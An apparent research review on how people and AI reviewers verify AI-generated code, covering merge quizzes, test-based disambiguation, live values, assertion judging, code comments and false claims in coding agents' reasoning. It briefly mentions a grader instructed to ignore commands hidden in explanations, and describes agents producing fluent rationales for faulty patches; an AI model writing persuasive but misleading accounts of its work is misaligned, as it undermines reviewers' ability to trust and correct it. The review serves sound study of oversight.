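Questions about code can only help if people do not already know the answers. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this with planted defects in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, which makes their experiment more relevant to review than one that uses a quiz. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each worked with three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice or turning a percentage into a grade. They wrote one program themselves and another with the help of the chat model Qwen3-32B. For the third task, they only read the description.

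The researchers then altered the code of all three programs, for example by reversing a condition, changing a plus to a minus or shifting a number by one, and asked participants to find the changes. They had not mentioned this task in advance, because participants might otherwise have studied the code unusually closely while producing it.

On average, participants finished the search 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI, and found 11% more of the planted defects. The paper's abstract does not call either difference statistically significant, but it reports that people who relied heavily on the chat model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. If that is right, a compulsory quiz has little room to improve understanding among people who work closely with the AI, and much more among those who hand over the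 whole task.

In an Anthropic trial, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI assistance, then gave them a quiz. According to Oertel and colleagues, those with AI scored lower, especially if they had let it write the code. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, reports a 17% loss across conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging (p = 0.01), and says the developers with AI were not significantly faster.

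Oertel and colleagues describe three other experiments, with mixed results. One, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance on the task but not understanding of the existing code, although those who frequently checked the code as they worked understood it much better. In the third, which is closer to present-day practice, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

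These experiments tested people who had helped produce the code. A reviewer usually knows less about the code at first, having neither written it nor chosen the AI's instructions. But someone who submits an agent's pull request may now be almost as unfamiliar with it as the reviewer, so the team can no longer assume that at least one person understands the change.

### Blocking the code until someone explains it

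Commit Comprehension Gate is a merge quiz that blocks a merge until the author has answered questions about the diff. If an agent wrote the code, whoever submits it would answer the questions. The quiz checks whether that person understands the change, but the reviewer still reads the diff as before unless the team gives them questions too.

Failing a quiz also has to be able to stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from effective gates, where the decision controls what happens next. A quiz would be advisory if failing it only left a note on the pull request.

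Controlled trials of merge quizzes on real pull requests seem scarce. The closest experiment is Sankaranarayanan's, which tested an "explanation gate" that blocked AI-generated code earlier, before it entered the programmer's files. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. One group programmed without AI, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model with the gate.

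The gate was a plugin for the code editor. When two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, appeared at once, the plugin treated the code as probably AI-generated and blocked it. The participant then had to explain how the code worked and how it handled changes to the program's data. GPT-4o graded the explanation from 1 to 5 and unlocked the code if the score was 3 or higher. Otherwise, it asked two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again.

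Explanations that only restated the code scored 1, and those that identified a relevant feature without connecting it to the rest of the code scored 2. Explanations of how the parts worked together and why scored 3. Those that also began to address unusual cases, possible bugs or limitations scored 4.

Both groups with AI produced programs that worked significantly better than those of the group without it, and the programs made with and without the gate did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). Participants then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. The failure rate was 77% among those who had used the AI freely and 39% among those who had used the gate. If the three groups were the same size, about 20 of 26 people failed in the first group and 10 of 26 in the second, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

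This experiment is the best evidence that compulsory explanations can leave programmers better able to repair AI-generated code. But working on a program after writing it is different from approving a change, and the experiment did not measure whether people rejected faulty code, which reviewers would have to do. The pass mark of 3 was also too low for reviewers, because people could reach it without considering a single possible bug. Reviewers would need to meet at least the standard for a 4.

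It is also unclear which part of the gate helped. No group had to wait for the same amount of time without explaining anything, so some of the benefit may have come from the interruption or from extra time looking at the code. The guiding questions may also have taught participants something. All the participants were new to React, so they had more to learn from an explanation than an experienced developer would.

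### Ways around the questions

Busy reviewers might type anything that lets them continue, and some of the designs would allow this. Ghosh and colleagues accepted every answer, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues revealed the solution after three failed attempts, so a student could get through by guessing. In the second study, students' accuracy scores averaged only 58% with lead-and-reveal and 76% with trace-and-predict, with full credit for a correct first attempt and half credit for a correct second attempt.

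Reviewers gain less from giving empty answers if the answers are graded. On Sankaranarayanan's scale, a participant who wrote only that clicking a button added a course to the list would have failed. People may also do more than the minimum. Participants in the experiment on AI plans had to examine the assumptions behind one step but on average examined several. However, they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, which reviewers at work do not usually get.

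A person can also ask another AI for the answer. To prevent cheating, Sankaranarayanan's plugin reversed direct edits to the file and instructed GPT-4o to ignore any commands hidden in the explanation, but it could not detect who had written the explanation. To protect participants' privacy, it recorded only the length of each explanation, so nobody can check afterwards for answers that came from a chatbot.

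The maintenance task partly addresses this objection because participants had to do it without AI, so a copied explanation would not have helped them. A team could similarly ask a few people each month to explain or repair a change they had approved, without using AI.

Announcing such a check might be enough to change how people read. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which people who stored information externally did worse on an unexpected memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew about the test beforehand, even though they still had to store the information that way. Those were memory tasks, so it is uncertain whether reviewers would respond the same way.

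People may also learn the form of the questions. The first question in the explanation gate was always the same, and answers earned credit for statements about cause and effect. After a few weeks, a developer could probably write an acceptable answer from a template without reading much of the code. Questions generated from each diff would be harder to prepare for, but students complained that some generated questions were about lines whose purpose was obvious.

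None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effect wears off. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the meals, an hour on the plans and two to two and a half hours on the programming tasks. A reviewer might have to answer such questions several times a day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would annoy people less and give them less practice at answering, but it requires a way to predict which changes are risky, and the available risk scores miss many defects.

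Even an honest, careful answer can fail to expose a defect if the answer key comes from the code. In the discount example from the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the documentation promises a discount to customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code gives it only to levels 3 and 4. Suppose a model reads the code and writes the question "Which customers get a discount?" A reviewer who relies on the documentation and answers "levels 2 to 4" will be marked wrong. An alert reviewer would then discover the defect, but a hurried one would change the answer to "3 and 4", pass the quiz and approve the code.

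Lead-and-reveal has the same weakness, because the AI's solution determines which next step counts as correct. It could be adapted for review by asking people to state the rule from the specification first, then showing their answer beside the code with neither marked as correct. If a reviewer wrote "levels 2 to 4" and the code's condition excluded level 2, the reviewer would have to decide which was wrong.

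## Expected outputs and runtime values

A reviewer who cannot easily say whether a function is correct may still know what it should return for one particular input. In the discount example, running the code for a customer at level 2 would show that the promised 10% is missing. Several tools try to make checking cheaper in this way. Some ask people to judge or supply an expected output, and others display the values of a program's variables as it runs. If people check shallowly because checking takes too much effort, such tools should help more than a compulsory pause. (The trace-and-predict exercise for students also displayed variable values, but it made people predict them, which added effort.)

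### One question that separates two programs

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested a workflow called TiCoder. A language model writes several candidate programs for the same request and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. The user sees one test and says whether the expected output is right. TiCoder then discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the user's answer.

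One of their examples is a request for a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The request does not say how many sequences there may be. Suppose the model writes these two candidates:

```python
def accepts_two(text):
    return re.fullmatch("[a-z]+_[a-z]+", text) is not None

def accepts_many(text):
    return re.fullmatch("[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+", text) is not None
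```

The first accepts exactly two sequences, and the second accepts two or more.

| Input | `accepts_two` | `accepts_many` |
|---|---|---|
| `aa_bb` | True | True |
| `Hello_world` | False | False |
| `aa_bb_cc` | False | True |

The candidates return different results only for `aa_bb_cc`, so TiCoder would ask the user whether the function should return `True` for it. It would discard `accepts_many` if the user says no and `accepts_two` if the user says yes. Either answer settles what the request meant, and the user doesn't have to read any code.

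With more candidates, TiCoder picks the test with the highest value of

score = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

where P is the number of candidates that pass the test and F the number that fail it. Among ten candidates, a test that five pass scores 1, and a test that nine pass scores 0.11. An even split removes half of the candidates whichever answer the user gives. The user can also say that a test makes no sense, for instance because it asks for the square root of a negative number, and then TiCoder discards nothing.

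TiCoder scores a test 0 if every candidate passes it or every candidate fails it, so it has no basis for asking about a mistake that all the candidates share. Both functions above reject `été_hiver`, because `[a-z]` covers only unaccented letters, and a user who wanted to allow French words would probably never be asked about them. Using this method in code review would also require generating alternative versions of a change, since a coding agent usually submits only one.

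### Fifteen programmers choose among five programs

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the workflow with 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities. The three tasks came from a collection of Python exercises for beginners. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and the correct solution from the collection. Participants could run the code and had up to 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was correct.

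Every participant did one task with all five programs shown from the start. In another, they first judged whether two expected outputs were right, and in a third they supplied the two outputs themselves. In both TiCoder versions, correct answers removed one or two of the faulty programs.

| Mean result | All five programs shown | Judging outputs | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
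| Seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence, from 0 to 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

People who judged outputs did significantly better than those who saw all five programs (p = 0.001). The gain from supplying outputs was not significant. Both versions significantly reduced the reported workload, but time and confidence did not differ significantly. The percentages do not match whole numbers out of 15 people, so they may be adjusted averages. As in the experiment on file order, the time people spent was unrelated to whether they were right (r = 0.016).

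One of the five programs was always correct, so becoming more suspicious could not raise anyone's score. But TiCoder also narrowed the choice to three or four programs, which raised the chance of a correct guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Guessing cannot explain a rate of 84%, but having fewer programs to compare probably helped in other ways too. A reviewer with a single finished change would get the examples without this narrowing, and the experiment does not show how much the examples help on their own.

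Some people also gave wrong answers about the outputs. One task asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list, so the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, the first gap between the numbers. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards the correct program and keeps those that return the user's wrong answer.

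The researchers also ran TiCoder on 427 exercises with a simulated user who never made this kind of mistake. The share of exercises for which GPT-4's first suggestion was correct rose from 67% to 82% after one answer and 84% after five. These figures are an upper limit for real users. The original TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used only simulated users.

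### Variable values beside the code

Live programming shows the values of a program's variables next to each line and updates them whenever the code changes. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight of the 17 participants had the live values. The other nine could run the code by clicking a button, but had to add print statements to see intermediate values.

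Each task had a ten-minute limit and came with five AI suggestions. The suggestions came from GitHub Copilot and a GPT-3.5 model, which are both long out of date. The first task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string and, in a tie, to choose the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. The second task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs and fill in missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

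| Result | Letter pairs, no live values | Letter pairs, live values | Dog table, no live values | Dog table, live values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong code | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Ran out of time while still judging | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Median share of time with the list of suggestions | 37% | 25% | 30% | 14% |

All six failures occurred without live values, but the difference was not significant in either task (p = 0.206 in each). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.03, but this test was not part of the study's analysis, and it combines two quite different kinds of failure.

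Ferdowsi and colleagues call the timeouts "under-reliance", but the participants who timed out had not reached a verdict, so they had not rejected correct code. The experiment therefore gives no false alarm rate, and it remains unknown whether live values make people reject correct code.

Live values helped expose the error in the letter-pair task because the string that the researchers supplied contained a tie. Five of the eight people with live values noticed that two pairs had the same count. Of the three people who accepted wrong code, one never ran it, and the other two ran only one suggestion and overlooked the tie. One of these two had also relied on a code comment that incorrectly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. With a string that had no tie, the live values would have looked normal. Displaying values makes it easy to examine the code's behavior on a given input,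 but someone still has to choose an input that triggers the fault.

In the dog-table task, people with live values reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. In the letter-pair task, the workload ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that most of the work in that task was debugging, because everyone with live values tried to repair the code, while a third of the others did not try. The times fit this explanation. The median time for letter pairs was almost four minutes longer with live values, but ten seconds shorter after the researchers excluded people who submitted wrong solutions. Accepting faulty code takes little time or effort, so a tool that exposes the fault can appear to make the task slower and harder.

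People with live values also spent less of their time with the list of suggestions, and the difference was significant for the dog table (p = 0.02). One of them reported barely looking at the code. That may be sensible for a calculation on a single table, which is how participants understood the task. But code in a pull request has to work on data nobody has seen yet, so checking values from one run cannot replace reading the code.

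### Whether people notice a wrong expectation

Running the code is already a common way to check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who program, 52.8% described running AI-generated code to see whether it worked without errors. Only 22.5% mentioned inspecting the output, and 19.4% reading the code. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how many errors respondents caught. Running the letter-pair program without an error message would not have revealed its fault, because the person has to compare the result with a correct expectation.

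*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers can judge whether an assertion is correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, which were about the return values of 26 short Python functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion. The 86 participants, all Python programmers, each judged ten assertions and were told to assume that the functions were correct.

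One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that kept repeats. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares it with `[1, 1]` and fails. The assertion looks plausible, and it holds whenever no shared element repeats in the first list.

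Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones (p < 0.001). Their confidence was about the same for both, roughly 4 out of 5. If calling an assertion incorrect counts as reporting a defect, the detection rate was 49% and the false alarm rate 26%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, so participants were only slightly able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them.

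Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. People judged assertions less accurately when the explanation did not match the assertion exactly than when it did (p = 0.037), yet they were more confident with an inexact explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked and often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. Developers who check this way can easily miss a wrong detail in an assertion that otherwise resembles the documentation.

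These results weaken the case for having people approve a model's expectations instead of its code. A single example is probably easier to judge than an assertion that must hold for every input. In the TiCoder experiment, everyone who saw the claim that `Hello_world` should count as lowercase rejected it, but only a handful of people saw it and the mistake was obvious. Having people supply the output prevents them from just agreeing with the model, but it also led to the wrong answer of 3 for the missing number. Fakhoury and colleagues tested too few people to establish which version is safer when the model's expectation is wrong.

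### Whole changes and their side effects

All of these experiments used small, self-contained code. A real pull request may change a database, call an outside service or affect what a user sees the next day, and such effects are hard to reduce to one input and one output. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that their workflow may be impractical when tests need elaborate setup. Ferdowsi and colleagues note that live programming needs a complete program that can run, a small example input and a person willing to look through a list of values that may be long.

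*Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (Etemadi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes *Collector-Sahab*, a tool that adds runtime values to diffs of Java code. The tool runs the same test on the old and new versions of a program and records the variables in the changed functions. It then looks for values that occur in only one version and adds the first relevant one to the diff. A reviewer can see, for example, that a changed condition turned one number into another, without running anything.

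The tool found such a difference for 555 of 584 bug fixes (95%), but it needs a test that runs the changed code, and the display is only as informative as that test. It shows that the behaviour changed but not whether the new behaviour is right. Eight participants rated the augmented diffs for usefulness, clarity and novelty, and generally liked the idea. The researchers did not measure whether the values helped anyone find a defect.

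*FlowCheck* lets people state what they expect from a web application without reading its code. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) designed it for people who build applications by instructing a coding agent. The user clicks on parts of the running application to complete a sentence such as "When I click Apply, the total updates." FlowCheck turns this into queries about the code and reports whether the expected connection exists. In their example, an agent adds a field for promotional codes, and the page shows a message that the discount has been applied, but the code never saves or displays the reduced total.

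The researchers had Claude Code build four applications and wrote 14 to 21 expectations for each. They then had an agent add subtle errors to the code that broke about half of these expectations, 30 in all. FlowCheck flagged all 30 with no false alarms. The researchers also asked language models to find bugs in the same code. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26 when given a list of features and edge cases to check.

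This test of the software involved no users. The errors violated expectations that the researchers had already written in FlowCheck's language, so the perfect score shows that the queries work but doesn't show whether people would think of the right expectations. Vir and colleagues plan a user study. Earlier in their research, they found 23 failures in applications built by three AI systems, and FlowCheck could fully express and check about half of them.

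FlowCheck also does not run the application or display runtime values. It checks where a value comes from but not how the code calculates it, so it would miss a 20% discount that the agent had coded as 80%. It also cannot fully check applications built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks that create much of the page only when the program runs. Language models can write the expectations too, just as other tools turn an agent's explanation into executable checks. But a person then has to notice when an expectation is wrong, and participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues did so only half the time.

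### Test results for weaker reviewer models

Researchers have also given execution results to AI reviewers instead of people. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked six language models to judge patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real issues in Python projects. Most of the faulty patches left something out. In one, the agent had to make a Django option accept only `True` or `False`. Its code checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, which looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 got through. Trying that input would have exposed the mistake.

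At first, the reviewers received an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, none of it independently checked. They then received the results of the project's official tests. The researchers chose the format of the test evidence for each model on 32 patches and used the other 122 for the comparison:

| Reviewer model | Defects caught, summary only | Correct patches rejected, summary only | Defects caught, official results | Correct patches rejected, official results |
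|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When the models saw only the summary, they rejected correct patches almost as often as faulty ones. When given the official results, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still rejected nearly half of the correct patches. The evidence it received included unchecked warnings as well as test results, and Guo and colleagues note that such warnings can distract a reviewer.

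The near-perfect scores are less impressive because the same official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so a model could score 100% by repeating the test result. The researchers present these scores as an upper limit, since nobody has such tests when a new change arrives. The experiment also did not measure how well people would use the evidence.

Guo and colleagues then tried a version that could work in practice, using newly generated tests. They kept only the tests that failed on the code before the patch, since a test of missing behaviour should fail there. The system combined these tests with automatic checks for errors caused by the patch and passed unresolved cases to the smallest Llama model. The whole system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the correct patches.

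A generated test that still failed after the patch was useful evidence, because 82% of those patches were faulty. A pass gave very little evidence that a patch was correct, since only 30% of the patches that passed their generated test were correct, compared with 26% of all the patches in the set.

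## Written rationales from the code's author or agent

A rationale explains in writing why code is the way it is, while test results and variable values show what the program did. It can be a code comment, a pull request description or an explanation of a fix. Coding agents write fluent rationales whether or not their code is correct. A rationale could reveal that the author misunderstood something, but it could also make any change look well considered, so that people accept more code, both correct and faulty. Most of the experiments lack the separate results for correct and faulty code needed to tell these effects apart.

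### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues give the clearest evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong answers. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the exit it proposed, while others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route to that exit. The mazes and explanations varied in difficulty. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they had an explanation. In easy mazes, an explanation made no clear difference, because solving the maze took little more effort than checking the route.

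A highlighted route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because a route to an unreachable exit must cross a wall, and the wall is on the same screen. A claim in a pull request that "the loader already validates these settings" is harder to check, because the reviewer has to find and read the loader. If that takes as long as reviewing the change without help, the maze results suggest that many reviewers will accept the claim without checking it.

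### Explained patches

*Explainable Automated Debugging via LLM-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of bug fixes. Its tool, AutoSD, has a language model propose a cause for a bug, test that hypothesis with a debugger and draw a conclusion before writing a patch. The explanation is the record of these steps.

Twenty participants, six of them professional developers, judged whether patches for six real bugs were correct. Those who saw AutoSD's explanations were more accurate on five of the six bugs and took about as long as those who did not. This is encouraging because most other aids that helped people find more errors also took more time. The explanations include observations from running the program, so they offer some evidence as well as an argument.

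The experiment was small, however. If explanations made no difference, results on at least five of six bugs would still lean the same way, for or against explanations, about 22% of the time. The paper's abstract also combines the results for correct and incorrect patches, so it doesn't show whether people rejected more bad patches or accepted more good ones. After the experiment, 70% of participants said they wanted explanations from repair tools, and 55% were satisfied with AutoSD's.

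### Comments make people adopt more code

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested the most common kind of rationale, comments in the code. Each of the 173 participants first tried to solve a LeetCode problem in JavaScript. They then saw GPT-4's solution and could use as much of it as they liked to revise their own. The researchers had asked the model for one version of each solution with "meaningful comments" and one with none, and each participant saw only one version.

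The researchers measured adoption by the similarity between the submitted program and the AI's solution, combining four measures based on identical lines and similar sequences of code. All four ignored comments, so participants could not score higher just by copying the comments. Participants who saw comments adopted significantly more of the AI's code (a coefficient of 0.336, p = 0.027). If the researchers standardized the combined score, this is about a third of a standard deviation. The effect remained after they controlled for age, gender and attitudes towards AI (0.354, p = 0.022).

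Li and colleagues had expected comments to matter less to experts, who can read code without them, but found no sign of this (p = 0.922 for the interaction). They suggest that experts may take comments as a mark of quality. However, expertise was self-reported, and half the participants had programmed for three years or less.

Every AI solution in the experiment was correct and passed all of LeetCode's tests, so the finding that comments increased adoption applies only to correct code. Comments would cause overreliance if they increased adoption of faulty code by the same amount, but adoption of faulty code should fall if they make faults easier to see. Li and colleagues recommend that toolmakers include comments to encourage adoption, which is sound advice only if the code is usually right or the comments help people notice when it isn't.

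Some evidence suggests that reviewers may rely too much on written rationales. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which even poor comments made people think code was more readable. In the live-programming experiment, one participant accepted a wrong program partly because of a misleading code comment.

The design may also have made participants more careful than usual. In pilot tests, many people copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem, so the researchers required participants to attempt the problem first. This resembles the forcing design in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers also excluded people who left the full-screen window for more than two seconds or submitted code that plainly did not address the problem. Comments could affect someone skimming a long diff quite differently.

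### Accurate explanations of flawed analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which all the work was flawed. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. They assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. A Llama model had written and run the code, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation.

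The researchers corrected any explanations that did not describe the code faithfully. The flaws were in the approach, and an attentive reader could find them in the text. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

The first study gave ten people strong reasons to be critical. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before looking for flaws. The three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Five noticed that the model had tested only one price. Most missed the flaw involving holidays, although marketing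 staff would know that holidays affect sales.

Participants were better at criticising steps that the explanation described than at noticing steps it left out. In the first task, nobody pointed out any of the useful variables the model had failed to add. This matters for code review because many faulty patches omit a case, and an explanation of what the code does usually omits it too.

In a second study, 18 other people read new explanations divided into numbered steps. For half the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the model had tested a single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Chance could explain this difference (Fisher's exact test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.13). People who saw alternatives found more flaws in four tasks and fewer in three, and some complained that the alternatives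 were too technical. Dividing the text into steps may help people notice simple mistakes, but the comparison with the first study is weak because the participants and the AI's answers differed.

Every analysis was flawed, so the experiment cannot show how often people would reject a correct one. Some criticisms were mistaken, such as a manager's view that the model should have used more data for testing than for training, but the paper gives no false alarm rate. Accurate explanations and explicit warnings were not enough for these readers, but there was no group without explanations, so the results do not show whether the explanations helped. Virk and Liu cite an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

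### Descriptions of agent-written pull requests

A direct test for code review would plant defects in some agent-written changes, give people the same changes with different descriptions, and count the defects found and the false alarms. Such trials from 2025 and 2026 seem scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of project records that found that coding agents differed in how they described their pull requests, and that features of the descriptions were associated with how much reviewers engaged and whether they merged the change. But the records cannot show whether a change was merged because the code was good or because its description was persuasive.

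### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers want better explanations. *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, both from October 2026, report a questionnaire about reviewing pull requests that people perceive as mostly written by AI. Both papers have 239 respondents from 31 countries, with the same recruitment and exclusions, so they evidently describe the same group of people and are not independent evidence. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

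| Share of respondents choosing each answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| *What most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve* | | |
| They can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| *What they most want to receive with the change* | | |
| A statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
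| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A person's statement that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for explanations as grounds for approval (p = 0.074). For AI-authored changes, respondents still most often wanted a statement of intent, but they also wanted to know which parts came from AI and who would answer for the code. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% of respondents stop reviewing an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. However, respondents were no more likely to want a named future maintainer for AI-authored changes (12.6%) than for human-authored ones (13.8%). They apparently wanted someone to claim to understand the code, which naming a maintainer doesn't do.

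Explanations mattered more for starting a review than for approving the change. Before reviewing an AI-authored pull request, 56.9% of respondents required a clear description or statement of intent, and 64.9% would postpone or skip one with a vague AI-written description. Only 8.8% said an explanation was what most often convinced them to approve. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

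AI authorship made the largest difference for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. If the automatic tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a human-authored refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% would do so for an AI-authored one. For security-sensitive code, few would accept a change without further explanation, whether a person (8.4%) or AI (5.4%) had written it. Part of the gap for refactoring may come from the questionnaire, because the question about AI-authored changes referred specifically to *human* explanation and always followed the question about human-authored changes.

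A survey can show what reviewers say they want, what would make them decline to start a review, and whether they say they treat two kinds of change differently. It cannot show whether they would read a rationale carefully, find more defects with it or be falsely reassured by it. People are often wrong about what helps them, as participants in the experiment on AI plans were. The respondents may also be unusual, since the researchers emailed developers with public addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, and people with strong views on AI code may have been more willing to reply.

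Some of these demands are also easy to meet without improving the review. An agent can write a clear description of a wrong change in seconds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggests that reviewers may give more weight to signs of human involvement because AI has made other signs of effort easy to produce. But a person can also sign a statement of ownership without understanding the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* recommends that submitters state which claims they checked personally, what evidence supports them and which questions remain open. The paper calls for controlled studies of whether such evidence helps reviewers detect defects.

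### What a rationale must contain to expose an error

The discount error, in which the code denied customers at level 2 the discount that the documentation promised them, can illustrate the difference between a useful rationale and a reassuring one. Suppose that a coding agent had written the code and described it in one of these ways:

| Invented rationale | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|
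| "Applies the membership discount correctly." | Nothing, because it makes no specific claim |
| "Customers above level 2 get 10% off." | The error, but only by comparing the claim with the documentation |
| "Levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, so the condition is `level > 2`." | The error, because the rule and the condition disagree |

The second rationale describes the code accurately but does not help a reader who has not read the documentation. A model that writes its explanation from the finished code will tend to produce this kind, because it has no other source for the rule. The third works because it states the requirement separately from the code and puts the two close together, so that a reader can check them on the spot, as with the route through the maze.

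A rationale can also reveal a false belief about the rest of the program. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a database. The agent wrote a validation method and reasoned that the program's configuration loader would call it. But the loader validated only the top-level sections of the configuration, so the method never ran and the program still accepted invalid settings. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the new method alone, but would know to check the loader after reading the agent's claim.

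### False claims in an agent's reasoning

Wang and colleagues examined how often such beliefs lead to faulty patches. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models released between December 2025 and September 2026. Another language model extracted 76,537 claims about the tasks from the models' reasoning text and checked them against the original code, the task description and software documentation. Two researchers reviewed a sample of the claims it had judged false and agreed with 86.3% of the judgements. After adjustment for this agreement rate, at least 9.6% of all the claims were false.

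Of the 400 attempts, 188 produced patches that failed the tests. A researcher corrected each of these patches, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims that could explain the defect, and found them for 127 patches (68%). To test the connection, they returned the agent to the point just before it submitted its patch, corrected one false claim and let it revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89%), though it might have found some of these defects if simply asked to look again. Only 21 of the 182 revised patches passed all the tests, mostly because they had other defects or because the tests did not cover the corrected behaviour.

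These results suggest that an agent's reasoning often contains the mistake behind a faulty patch. But the checker flagged false claims in almost every attempt, whether the patch failed (186 of 188) or passed (205 of 212). A reviewer who rejected every change with a false claim in its reasoning would reject nearly all of them. Many false claims do no harm, because the agent later corrects itself or the patch does not depend on them. In the failed attempts, only about one false claim in 26 was linked to a defect.

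Finding that one claim would take a lot of work, because an average attempt contained 191 claims and the false ones usually looked plausible. Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent function, file or other object. Most either misdescribed how real code behaved or applied a rule too broadly. The researchers had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they knew the patch had failed and had already worked out how to correct it.

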